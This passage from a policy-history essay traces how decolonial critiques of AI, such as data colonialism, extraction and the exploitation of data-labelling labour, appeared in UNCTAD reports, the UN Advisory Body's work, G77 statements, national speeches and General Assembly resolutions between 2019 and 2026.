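In its *Digital Economy Report 2019*, UNCTAD turned these grievances into an economic argument. The report describes a "data value chain" in which firms collect data, store it, analyse it and turn it into "digital intelligence", meaning predictions and other insights they can sell or use. Most of the value appears at the last stage because, as Thatcher and colleagues had also argued, single records are worth little until a company combines them. UNCTAD warned that countries could become "mere providers of raw data" while paying for the intelligence foreign platforms made from it.

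UNCTAD made the same argument about data that Prebisch had made about commodities such as coffee. It recommended that countries learn to "refine" their data at home, much as Prebisch had wanted them to build factories. The overview of its 2019 report sets out the whole argument without mentioning colonialism.

In its 2021 report, UNCTAD drew explicitly on older arguments. It wrote of a "new centre–periphery model" and of "unequal exchange", an established term in dependency theory, and compared data exporters with countries that specialise in natural resources. By then it was also citing Kwet, Couldry and Mejias, and the activist lawyer Renata Ávila, author of *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism* (2018). These citations appear in a discussion of sovereignty, and the warning about raw data does not depend on them. The scholarship gave UNCTAD more terms for a position it already held.

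UNCTAD changed Prebisch's division of the world into centre and periphery. In 2019 the United States and China accounted for 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. Europe had 4 percent, and Africa and Latin America together had 1 percent. The new centre therefore includes a developing country, China, and the periphery includes Germany and Japan, although UNCTAD adds that rich countries on the periphery are much better prepared to respond. This complicates matters for the G77 and China, whose most powerful participant belongs to the centre.

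The comparison with raw materials is weak because Prebisch's mechanism depends on export and import prices. Most personal data crosses borders without a price, so nobody can calculate whether a country's terms of trade in data are getting worse. Some economists see no problem in the imbalance, since free data flows bring consumers cheaper services and let countries specialise. UNCTAD reports their view but favours intervention. It concedes, however, that the link between storing data at home and economic development is "not so evident". Data kept in Nairobi creates little value if nobody there has the skills, computing power and customers to use it.

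### What was left for the scholars to add?

Scholars in law, communication, computer science and anthropology arrived at similar ideas about colonialism and technology at almost the same time. In his 2025 intellectual history, Nothias attributes this to older precedents and to the work of Global South activists over the previous decade. He told NYU that the activists had in many ways "inspired the current wave of critical scholarship".

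The chronology supports him. Knowledge Commons Brasil was writing about digital colonialism by about 2014, while all 51 academic studies in the review by García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo date from 2015 or later. This does not prove that academics took the idea from campaigners, and the two groups overlap. Ávila, for example, is a campaigner, but the reviewers counted her 2018 article as scholarship. A diplomat who speaks of digital colonialism may therefore have taken the phrase from a campaign, a journal or someone who worked in both.

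The table separates older demands, which governments inherited, from arguments that became prominent with the recent critique. The newer arguments also have precursors, such as the dispute over satellite images, but they changed what the complaint was about. A government's use of them is better evidence of the scholarship's influence than a request for technology transfer, which the G77 has been making for fifty years.

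| Inherited | New |
|---|---|
| Technology transfer: easier access to patents, equipment and know-how | Data as the thing taken, from people's daily lives as well as from a country's territory |
| Voice: an equal part in writing international rules | Labelling labour: poorly paid work that trains AI systems for foreign clients |
| Policy space: freedom to choose economic and regulatory policies | Colonial assumptions inside models and ethics codes, which can persist even when a country owns the technology |

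## By what routes did the ideas reach the United Nations?

A claim that decolonial scholars influenced a UN text needs evidence that others can check. A citation is the most direct evidence because it proves that the text's writers knew the work. A person's involvement in both decolonial scholarship and a UN body proves only that an idea could have reached the UN, unless that person's argument later appears in something the body wrote. A shared phrase counts as evidence if it is distinctive and the scholars used it first. "Coloniality" or "data colonialism" would be much better evidence than "colonialism", which diplomats used at the UN for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

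UNCTAD's 2021 report on the digital economy is the clearest link between the scholarship and a UN publication, because it cites several of the scholars. But UNCTAD had reached its position on raw data by 2019, so the citations do not show that the scholars changed it.

### Members of the Advisory Body

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how to govern the technology internationally. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and senior executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Abeba Birhane and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye were the members most likely to bring decolonial ideas to the body.

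Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist, belongs to the decolonial school. In her 2020 article *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, she argued that Western technology companies dominate African countries much as colonial powers did, except that corporations lead the process and imported "solutions" replace brute force. She added that these imports hold back local products. Her profile in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* mentions her audits of the large datasets used to train AI models but not this article, so the UN may have wanted her mainly for the audits.

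Ndiaye, a lecturer at a digital university in Senegal, had advised the African Union on its AI strategy. He made the colonial argument publicly while serving on the Advisory Body. "The biggest threat for me is colonization," he said in UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024). He feared that multinationals would impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones, an argument very close to Birhane's. He also warned that companies might use Africans as guinea pigs, perhaps even for implanted chips, without anyone knowing. Mohamed and colleagues had made a similar complaint about testing in 2020.

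These parallels are suggestive, but Ndiaye cited nobody in the interview, and Africans had other reasons to fear experiments. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer tested an unapproved antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic, and the resulting lawsuits went on for years. The phrase "digital colonization" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the headline, and Ndiaye spoke only of "colonization" in the interview.

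By September 2026 Ndiaye was using a fuller definition. Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that colonialism historically involved control of resources, knowledge and the "terms of exchange", and that all three are visible in African AI. Control of knowledge is a central theme in Quijano's work, and the terms of exchange were Prebisch's subject. Because the definition fits both the decolonial tradition and the much older economic one, we cannot tell from it which he learned from.

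Several other members of the Advisory Body had ties to relevant institutions. Anna Abramova, who directs an AI centre at a Moscow university, had helped draft UNCTAD's digital economy reports of 2019 and 2021. Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer, had been a consultant for CIPESA, an East African digital rights group that later backed a joint civil-society statement to the UN. Craig Ramlal was also a member, but he wrote his essay on Caribbean AI safety in 2025, after the body had finished its report.

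Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a specialist in AI and law who has advised the Saudi government, had belonged to the expert group that prepared UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Her career shows that experts moved between UN bodies, but it is not evidence that she brought decolonial theory with her.

### What the Advisory Body wrote

The UN's Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its best-known finding is that seven rich countries had joined all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African Group.

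Much of the report covers the same ground as the decolonial critique. It observes that AI's raw materials, "from critical minerals to training data", come from around the world while wealth and power become concentrated. It calls for decent conditions for people who label data and moderate content. It compares the market for training data to a "wild west" where one operating principle seems to be "grab what you can and hide it in opaque algorithms".

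The strongest resemblance is in how the Advisory Body approached risk. It proposed starting from vulnerability, so that governments would ask "who" is at risk and "where" as well as "what" the risk is. This recalls Mohamed and colleagues' objection to the Asilomar principles. However, disaster planners and public health officials also routinely start from the most vulnerable groups, so the Advisory Body could have taken the method from them.

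The Advisory Body's remedies differ more clearly from the scholarship. It recommended "well-governed global marketplaces" for anonymised training data and fair compensation for the people the data describes. Couldry and Mejias oppose such payments. The Advisory Body also specified that its proposed data framework would not create new data rights. The executive summary of its report contains no form of the word "colonial".

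No one can tell which member of the Advisory Body was responsible for which passage of its report. The report calls itself a "majority consensus" and states that no member is expected to endorse every point. Birhane might have pressed for the reference to data labelling, but so might any of her colleagues. The Advisory Body's membership therefore firmly links it to decolonial scholarship, but that scholarship's influence on the report's text can't be established.

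The Advisory Body had a large effect on UN institutions. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel "the direct product" of one of its recommendations. According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the recommendations also inspired governments when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. The Compact and the final report appeared in the same month, so any influence must have come mostly through the earlier interim report and the members' regular briefings of governments. Governments took from the Advisory Body a design for a panel and a dialogue, which they could support without accepting any view about colonialism.

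Journalists have sometimes added the colonial language themselves. In March 2026 Brandcom's *AI Set To Fuel Africa's Digital Colonization, UN Panel Warns* attributed a warning about "digital colonization" to the whole Scientific Panel, which did not publish its preliminary report until July. The article drew on a radio interview in which Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese AI researcher at Princeton, discussed data labelling in Kenya. When the report came out, Camara's *Inclusion, données, expertises* summarised it for Senegalese readers as a warning about growing dependence, under a headline about Africa becoming a "colony of AI". Neither headline is good evidence that the Panel as a body adopted the colonial critique.

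### Reports on racism

The Human Rights Council appoints independent experts, called special rapporteurs, to investigate particular subjects. Their reports are a more promising route for these ideas than a large advisory body, because each report has one named author who does not have to reach agreement with technology executives.

E. Tendayi Achiume, a legal scholar from Zambia, was the special rapporteur on racism when she wrote *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020), which analysed how the design and use of new technology can discriminate by race, including through institutions and social structures. She told the Council that technology is not neutral or objective, according to UN News' *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination*. The UN's human rights experts publicised her report as a call for justice and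 reparations. Later in 2020, she continued the analysis in a report on digital border and immigration enforcement (UN, 2020).

*Decolonial AI*, by Mohamed and colleagues, appeared in July 2020, too late to be a source for the first report, which is dated 18 June. Achiume could have read Couldry and Mejias or Kwet, whose articles were already in print, but she already knew decolonial thought. In 2019 she had published a law review article called *Migration as Decolonization* and submitted a report to the same Council on "global extractivism and racial equality".

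Achiume's work is therefore firm evidence that a scholar brought decolonial thought to the UN. But she drew it from international law and had applied it to mining and migration before she turned to algorithms, so her work is only suggestive evidence of influence by the scholars who wrote about AI.

Her successor, Ashwini K.P., devoted the 2024 report *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* to AI. It divided the ways AI can contribute to discrimination into problems with data, problems with algorithm design, deliberate discriminatory use and a lack of accountability. Most researchers who study algorithmic bias would recognise this list, even those with no interest in colonial history. At the end of that year, a UN working group on people of African descent warned that regulators' neglect could normalise the "inherent racism" of AI systems (UN,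 2024).

All of these reports deal with what Mohamed and colleagues call algorithmic oppression, but the shared subject is weak evidence that the AI scholarship influenced them. The UN has had a convention against racial discrimination since 1965, and it covers policies with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. A lawyer could start from the convention and reach many of the same conclusions about predictive policing or biased hiring software. A footnote citing the AI scholarship would be stronger evidence, especially if it supported a conclusion that the law did not already provide.

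### Indigenous data sovereignty

The route is easier to trace in the UN's work on Indigenous peoples because of a distinctive phrase. In 2026 the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, held a panel on AI. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the chair warned that AI could create "new forms of digital inequality, colonialism, technological exploitation, and dispossession". She asked for Indigenous peoples to have authority over data about their communities, territories and knowledge.

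Maren Storslett, who represented the Sámi Parliament in Norway, based the same claim on the right to self-determination. She asked whose values AI systems contain and described the pressure that data centres and related mining put on Sámi land. An Australian diplomat, a First Nations woman, then told the meeting that her government considered Indigenous data sovereignty central to AI that respects human rights. Australia is a former settler colony, so its support shows how widely the phrase has been accepted.

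None of them cited a scholar in these speeches, but the term "Indigenous data sovereignty" is distinctive enough to trace. Indigenous researchers, including the Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai, developed it at a workshop in Canberra in 2015 and in a book the next year. That was a decade before the UN panel and about two years before Couldry and Mejias published their article on data colonialism. The Indigenous researchers relied on the UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. So the idea began partly at the UN, passed through universities and Indigenous organisations, and returned to the UN as a claim about AI.

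Indigenous data sovereignty is probably the best case of scholarship giving UN speakers both a term and the reasoning behind it. It belongs to a separate school from the work of Couldry and Mejias, who argue that everyone loses when life becomes data. Its own authors make a more specific demand, that particular peoples should decide how others collect and use data about them. That could in principle allow a good deal of collection.

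### How campaigners got into the room

Civil-society organisations had the most regular contact with UN negotiators. In *Furthering a rights-based digital agenda at the United Nations General Assembly* (2024), Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, attributes existing inequalities to "centuries of colonial and neo-colonial underdevelopment" and finds far more evidence of digital technology amplifying them than of it solving the world's problems.

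Research ICT Africa had access to officials, according to the same article. It worked with the UN Economic Commission for Africa to bring African views into the Global Digital Compact, and it gave the African Union technical support for its data policy framework. It also made a submission to the Advisory Body, but this was one of more than 250. It planned to discuss African data at South Africa's mission to the UN in September 2024, while leaders gathered to adopt the Compact.

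The next day's programme included an event on global data rules hosted by IT for Change, a research and campaigning organisation in Bengaluru. Colombia, Portugal, UNCTAD and the UN human rights office were due to take part. This gave campaigners, diplomats and UN economists at least one scheduled opportunity to hear the same arguments together.

Research ICT Africa had access to the negotiations but did not get the text it wanted. It objected mainly that the third, fourth and fifth drafts of the Compact neglected fair access to essential digital public goods. Its director, Alison Gillwald, complained that the Compact repeated "mythologies of tech solutionism", though she still valued the process as a place to work on digital inequality. There is firm evidence that campaigners' ideas reached the negotiations, but on this point it does not show them reaching the agreed text.

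IT for Change also had a direct route into India's government. Parminder Jeet Singh, then its executive director, sat on the committee that India set up in 2019 to propose rules for non-personal data, such as traffic patterns or crop yields. In its 2020 draft, the committee recommended that communities have rights over non-personal data about them. Campaigners later brought a similar demand to the UN.

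Between the New Delhi summit and the Global Dialogue, IT for Change's online magazine, Bot Populi, published an essay that combined the colonial argument with proposals for the UN. *AI regulation talk* (2026) called on everyone involved to reject the "extractive colonial apparatus" of infrastructure controlled by large technology companies. It argued that the Global South had become a testing ground whose data, labour and natural resources enriched those companies. It also asked for a precautionary approach to AI, and for "the powerful and the plunderers" to bear more of the burden.

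### The joint statement of July 2026

Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, put these ideas directly to the Global Dialogue. The Forum has 45 civil-society organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). Research ICT Africa works with both. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) is dated 3 July, three days before the Dialogue opened. Lean reported on the statement in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026) for Third World Network, a campaigning organisation in Penang that has followed UN development talks for decades.

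The full text, in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), opens with the claim that AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". The coalitions argue that the South supplies labour, minerals, land, energy and water but has little power over the results. They blame "a handful of US and Chinese" companies, which they say control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. By including Chinese companies, the coalitions come closer to Couldry and Mejias's position than to Kwet's.

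The statement cites no scholars and contains neither "coloniality" nor "data colonialism". The word "neocolonial" is much older than the scholarship and had already appeared in the General Assembly's 1974 declaration on a new economic order. The complaint about "devalued, dehumanizing labor" in AI training is more recent and stronger evidence of a connection to the scholarship. But African data workers and their unions had also publicised that complaint, so the coalitions could have learned it from them. Apart from a request for "pluralistic knowledge", the statement barely addresses colonial assumptions inside AI models.

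Most of the coalitions' five demands also have earlier sources in diplomacy, human rights work or AI research.

| Demand | What the coalitions propose | Where similar ideas appeared earlier |
|---|---|---|
| End AI extractivism | A precautionary approach, with a global minimum standard for work, knowledge, economies and the environment | Latin American debates about mining; the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration |
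| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South | Climate diplomacy |
| End corporate impunity | A moratorium on high-risk systems and a binding UN treaty on transnational companies | UN human rights officials; treaty talks that began after a 2014 Human Rights Council resolution |
| Fair data governance | "Development sovereignty" over cross-border data, with community rights over its reuse | Indian data policy and UNCTAD's reports |
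| Global public compute | A "CERN for AI", with a central hub and research centres that share computing power | Proposals by AI researchers since at least 2017 |

The wording of the coalitions' proposed moratorium seems to have come from the UN. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. The coalitions ask for one in almost the same words, but write "high" risk instead of "serious". They give remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons as examples. Their moratorium would apply wherever companies sold such systems, including in rich countries, and a government could support it purely on human rights grounds.

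The coalitions' proposal for public computing power resembles that of the Advisory Body, which in 2024 recommended a global fund for AI that would pay for shared computing resources. The Advisory Body named CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one model to learn from, but it was careful not to promise access to the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggle to obtain. The coalitions go further by calling for a global public facility.

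The decolonial critique adds a single explanation for demands that campaigners might otherwise have made separately. If AI repeats colonial extraction, labour standards, data rights, climate-style burden sharing and public computing all become remedies for the same injustice. The scholars may have helped the coalitions make that connection, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the activists who were writing about digital colonialism before most of the scholars did.

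### From the statement to a UN text

The coalitions published their statement too late to have much effect on the first Dialogue's programme, but they had intervened earlier. Both made submissions to the official consultations in April 2026, and the Global Digital Justice Forum's submission covered the Dialogue's themes, structure and outcomes. The Forum also delivered a statement at the third online consultation, and the Association for Progressive Communications lists a joint letter to the co-chairs about participation. These interventions record what the campaigners asked for and when. Showing that they had influence would require further evidence, such as a programme change that matched one of their requests and that no government had already proposed.

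The Dialogue's rules also limited what it could do with the July statement. The coalitions urged it to "commit" to their five demands, but the co-chairs' summary could record the demands but not bind anyone to them. The part of the moratorium that concerned autonomous weapons was largely outside the Dialogue's non-military remit.

The negotiations on "common understandings" for the second Dialogue, in May 2027, will be a better test of the coalitions' influence. If the word "neocolonial" survived in the agreed text, it would be weak evidence of that influence, because governments have used the word for so long. "AI extractivism" would be much stronger evidence. A sentence about the people who label data would also be some evidence, if the drafting record showed who had proposed it.

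## How much of this language do governments use at the UN?

Governments discuss AI at the UN far more than they used to, but few describe it in colonial terms. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening of the July 2026 Global Dialogue, Guterres recalls that only two other leaders mentioned AI when he raised it in the General Assembly in 2017. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, gives later figures from Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi president of the General Assembly, who counted five delegations that raised AI in 2022 and 128 in 2026, about two thirds of the membership.

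Colonial vocabulary appears in a few national speeches, but not in the joint statements of developing countries or the resolutions that the whole Assembly adopts. Some of the arguments behind it remain even where the vocabulary is dropped.

### The speeches of September 2026

The Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, invoked colonialism most openly in that month's general debate. "This is colonisation by data. It does not arrive with ships and flags," he told the Assembly, according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). He called data the newest raw material in the world economy, as UNCTAD had in effect been doing since 2019. He also argued that digital platforms could take information from developing societies and return versions of their identities shaped elsewhere, which raises the issue of who gets to describe a people as well as who profits from them.

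IANS reported remarks about AI from eight national delegations, and only Davis's contained the word "colonisation". Reporters look for striking phrases, so they would probably have quoted others like it. But eight is a small share of the 128 delegations, and a proper count would require searching every speech.

Other leaders made related arguments in different words. Tonga wanted countries to keep control of their own data, and objected to new technology that draws on the Pacific's data, biodiversity and traditional knowledge but gives island communities little in return. By grouping data with biodiversity, Tonga linked AI to an older dispute over who should benefit from plants and traditional remedies. Philip J. Pierre, the prime minister of Saint Lucia, said the digital future "must not be owned by a few" and warned of a hierarchy in which a few corporations and powerful states control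 the systems everyone else uses.

Belize came close to the scholars' claim that technology can carry old hierarchies forward. Hipolito (2026), in *Briceño Tells UN "Old Inequalities" Risk Being "Written Into the Code"*, reports that Prime Minister John Briceño made this point in an address that also raised reparatory justice. Guterres had used a similar image in July, telling the Global Dialogue that when power imbalances are hardwired into technology, "inequality becomes part of the code". Briceño's speechwriters may have borrowed the image from Guterres, or both may have reached for an obvious pun, and neither would require having read a decolonial scholar.

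Most of the other reported requests were the familiar ones for a voice in making rules and a share of the benefits. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Maldives wanted every country to have a say in the global rules. Saint Kitts and Nevis sought a meaningful role for small island states in particular, according to ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026).

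None of these reports mentions the people who label data or moderate content. A country competing for outsourcing contracts, such as Kenya, gains little by telling the Assembly that the work is exploitative.

AI was also a minor theme in some of these addresses. In Saint Lucia, HTS News 4orce's *PM Pierre Calls for Rebuilding International Trust in UNGA Address* (2026) presented Pierre's speech as an appeal for action on conflict and climate change.

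### How the Bahamas came to speak of colonisation

Davis had used similar language for at least a year before he used it at the General Assembly. In 2025 he opened the annual conference of CANTO, the Caribbean telecommunications association, in Nassau. Caribbean National Weekly's *Bahamas PM Philip Davis warns Caribbean countries of 'digital colonization'* reports that he urged the region to avoid becoming "tenants in a house we do not own". He complained that Caribbean governments used foreign platforms to communicate with their own citizens and stored national data on servers outside their jurisdiction.

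Two of his ministers took up the theme in August 2026. The Tribune's *Sebas warns govt against modern 'digital colonialism'* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, the innovation minister, warned against letting foreign companies or consultants run critical government systems that the country could not audit, retrieve its data from, or move to another provider. In the same week, The Tribune's *Minister* (2026) reported that Jerome Fitzgerald, the economic affairs minister, feared a new form of "colonisation" if the Caribbean lost control of its digital development. The DropTimes' *Bahamian Minister Sets Out Four Digital Sovereignty Priorities for the Caribbean* (2026) describes his speech to that year's CANTO conference, where he called for stronger control over data and cloud infrastructure. Colonial language was therefore an established theme for this government.

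On 2 September Davis took the argument to a policy forum in Nassau held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. His speech, *Prime Minister Davis's Remarks at the Opening Ceremony* (Davis, 2026), begins with a lighthouse that the British Imperial Lighthouse Service built on a Bahamian cay and first lit in 1863. Shipping interests elsewhere, not Bahamians, had petitioned for it to protect their ships, because about one vessel a month was being wrecked on the nearby reef.

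The example is well chosen because the lighthouse was useful and presumably saved lives. Davis objected to who had decided to build it and for whom. The same objection could apply to a cable or data centre that benefits its host country.

At the forum, Davis also questioned the usual phrase "digital divide". Bahamas Office of the Prime Minister's *Bahamas Prime Minister Calls on Small Island States to Reject "Sovereignty Discount"* says he asked small island states to stop being rule-takers and proposed a joint agenda on data, infrastructure, resilience, space and technical capacity. He wanted them to have it ready for the ITU's main treaty conference in Doha in November. The forum could adopt only non-binding "Opinions", but Davis cared about them because "they travel", according to ZNS Bahamas' *PM Davis speaks on behalf of Small Island Developing States* (2026). He evidently hoped that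 wording agreed in a minor forum would later appear in a more important one.

Davis's vocabulary could have come from several places. "Colonisation by data" is very close to Couldry and Mejias's term, and his point about identity resembles their work and Quijano's. But the rest of his General Assembly speech suggests another source, the Caribbean's own colonial history. In *National Statement by Prime Minister Philip Davis* (Davis, 2026), he recalls that when governments founded the UN in 1945, nearly one in three people lived under colonial rule, Bahamians among them. "For 500 years, the Caribbean was somebody's backyard," he says, and he compares sovereignty that needs permission to a lease. He had used the image of a tenant in 2025 when discussing foreign platforms, and here he applies it to small states in general.

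The occasion also mattered. The Tribune's *PM* (2026) reports that the speech came days after a public dispute with Washington over undercover American drug investigations in the Bahamas. Davis also asked countries that had profited from slavery to engage with the Caribbean's ten-point plan for reparations. A Caribbean prime minister who talks about colonialism in such a speech is applying familiar political language to a new subject. He did not need the scholarship to know that history, though it may have sharpened one phrase.

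### Four G77 statements

The G77 made four statements during the Global Dialogue's preparation and opening in 2026. None of them contains the words "colonial", "colonialism" or "neocolonial", but they differ in how close they come to the critics' arguments.

In January, the Group of 77 (2026) opened with its traditional requests for finance, training and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries", and raised concerns about connectivity and skills. Apart from the references to AI, most of the statement could have come from a negotiation on the internet in 2005.

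The Group of 77 was more specific on 8 April, when it commented on the Dialogue's draft programme. It asked for discussion of the energy and water that data centres use, and of the critical minerals in AI hardware, which "often originate in the Global South". It also wanted time for AI's effect on the labour market, the accountability of technology companies, and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions. None of the other three statements mentions minerals or the labour market. "Labour market" here most naturally refers to people who may lose their jobs to AI, and the group did not mention the people who train it.

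The group obtained only part of what it asked for, even on procedure. It had encouraged the co-chairs to avoid simultaneous sessions because many of its delegations are too small to attend two at once. The programme in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications* still allowed up to two thematic discussions in parallel. The group had also suggested keeping ministers' speeches in one block, but the co-chairs spread them over both days. The UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer pointed out from the platform that the title of the session on AI's wider implications did not mention the environment, and said she hoped to see it named on the agenda next year. The session's co-chair then included it among the topics.

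On 8 May, the Group of 77 made the fullest of the four statements. It said that a few countries and companies, "mainly from the North", control the AI industry's data, computing power and technical ability. It argued that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" and that technology should be transferred on fair and equitable terms. It asked governments to treat data as a strategic asset for development, not merely as a commodity, and objected to the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation. The group also feared that systems trained on a few languages would make cultures more alike and erode linguistic diversity. This was the closest it came to claiming that AI models carry colonial assumptions.

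The words "mainly from the North" allowed China to join this criticism. UNCTAD and the campaigners had named China or its companies alongside the United States, but a bloc that negotiates with China could hardly do the same. The group also called for careful examination of measures that restrict the flow of technology. It named no country, but the best-known example is the US limit on exports of advanced chips to China.

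By the opening of the Dialogue in July, the Group of 77 had dropped several of these points. It told ministers that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". It still objected that computing power, data and expertise were concentrated, but no longer said where. It did not repeat its objections to surveillance or technology restrictions. The group now saw merit in "further exploring" the idea of using data for development. It kept the demand it had added in May for respect for national sovereignty and policy space.

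The omissions do not necessarily mean that the group had retreated. The May session dealt with two specific themes, AI's implications and the gap in capacity, which left room for detail. The July statement had to cover the whole subject in front of ministers and potential donors. But the 134 countries could have reused a phrase they had already accepted in May with little further negotiation, so the omissions probably reflect a choice about tone.

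National delegates were sometimes franker. At the same meeting, Gabon's digital economy minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, accepted that AI is "largely shaped by Western culture and values", according to the automatic transcript, which the UN does not treat as an official record. But he expected large opportunities from adapting AI to local conditions. He also thought developing countries would gain disproportionately from technology that turns unwritten knowledge into structured data, a conversion that some decolonial scholars regard as the problem.

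### Training data as "a sovereign resource"

The boldest proposal about data in a joint position came from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank in Geneva that developing countries set up to support their negotiators. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) recommends categorising AI training data as "a sovereign resource". The South Centre argues that developing countries should control how others mine their national data and should benefit equitably from its use.

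"Mined" is the vocabulary of extractivism, and "sovereign resource" recalls the claim to sovereignty over natural resources that developing countries wrote into the 1974 declaration on a new economic order. The South Centre also fears a kind of dependence that fits AI better than it fits minerals such as copper. A country might come to rely on foreign systems trained on its own data. It would then be buying back something made partly from its own people's records and writing.

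In July, the South Centre and the G77 said in almost the same sentence that AI is "first and foremost a development issue". The shared wording suggests common drafting or at least close contact, as might be expected since the centre exists to advise these governments. But the G77 did not adopt the stronger proposal of sovereignty over data, which it called "a strategic resource".

One difficulty with the proposal is deciding which data belongs to which country. Patient records from a hospital in Kampala are plainly Ugandan, but a public web page in Swahili might come from Kenya, Tanzania or a student in Toronto, and a developer who collects billions of pages has no simple way to tell. A government could enforce a licensing rule much more easily for hospital records than for public web pages, although developers have trained large language models mostly on public web pages.

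The word "sovereignty" is no longer radical in these debates. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript from the Dialogue, a speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank defends "technological sovereignty" for Latin America. She defines it as keeping the capacity to govern data, infrastructure and AI in the public interest, and adds that it does not mean doing everything alone. A development bank can support that kind of sovereignty, but it would find it harder to support a state's right to charge for training data.

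### What the whole Assembly has adopted

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, which governments adopted without a vote in March 2024. That July they adopted 78/311, a Chinese proposal on building AI capacity in developing countries, also without a vote. The table compares these two resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325 with the speeches and joint positions.

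| Text | Colonial terms | Extraction | Labour | Sovereignty or policy space | Divide or capacity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, September 2026, as reported | Bahamas | Bahamas, Tonga | None | Bahamas, Tonga | Widespread | None from the developing countries quoted |
| G77, January | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| G77, April | No | Critical minerals | Labour market | No | Yes | No |
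| G77, May | No | No, but data is more than a "commodity" | No | Both | Yes | No, but "systemic risks" |
| G77, July | No | No | No | Both | Yes | No, but "human oversight" |
| South Centre, July | No | Data is "mined" | Workers and a "just transition" | Both | Yes | No |
| Four Assembly texts, 2024–25 | No | No | Nothing on data labour | Some deference to national priorities | Yes | No, but "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |

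Only the argument about divides and capacity appears at every level. Both Washington and Beijing were willing to sponsor it, and each could then present itself as a partner of developing countries. It also commits governments to little, because "capacity-building" can mean a national computing centre or a two-day workshop. A government that wants a computing centre can vote for the same text as one that will pay only for a workshop.

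The phrase has nonetheless produced some practical results. In December 2025, governments concluding a twenty-year review of the UN's work on the information society encouraged partnerships on training and access to AI resources, according to Global Issues' *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* (2025). They also asked UN agencies to map what was already available. The result, which officials presented at the Global Dialogue, listed 623 initiatives by 66 UN bodies, according to the UN's transcript. Only 87 of them involved more than one body, and tools and research papers greatly outnumbered training programmes. That explains why the G77 asked, at the same meeting, for capacity-building to "move beyond isolated training activities" and support universities, regulators and research centres.

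The demand for a voice has also survived in UN institutions. Resolution 79/325 reserves one of the Panel's co-chairs for a developing country. It also provides for travel support for developing countries' delegates, in a paragraph that the G77 cites. These gains are modest, but travel support matters because delegates who cannot afford to attend have no influence on the wording.

Governments took up demands for money in a weaker form. In the Compact, they did not adopt the Advisory Body's proposed global fund, and asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposal into account. The G77 complained in April that the fund was missing from the Dialogue's programme, but in July it asked governments to put the voluntary options into operation. Guterres told the same meeting that he would shortly send the Assembly his recommendations for a fund.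 He called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure, which had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year.

The G77 wants technology transfer on "fair and equitable terms", and the South Centre would make it mandatory. UN texts, including the Compact, normally provide for it on "mutually agreed terms" instead, which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. The complaint about concentration is better reflected in the Compact, where governments acknowledged that existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power need attention, although they named no company and adopted no remedy.

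The General Assembly's texts on AI contain nothing about labellers' pay, compensation for data already taken, or colonial history as a cause of the present imbalance. Each of these would identify someone who owes something. A donor can accept that a country lacks computing power without accepting responsibility for the shortage, but this is harder if the donor also accepts that the shortage exists because others took the country's resources.

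The distinction also applies to the AI risk agenda. Negotiators kept the words "safe, secure and trustworthy", but an explicit warning about loss of control would raise the question of which companies should stop doing what. Negotiators have therefore removed the most pointed claims of both camps.

### How developing countries received the Panel's report

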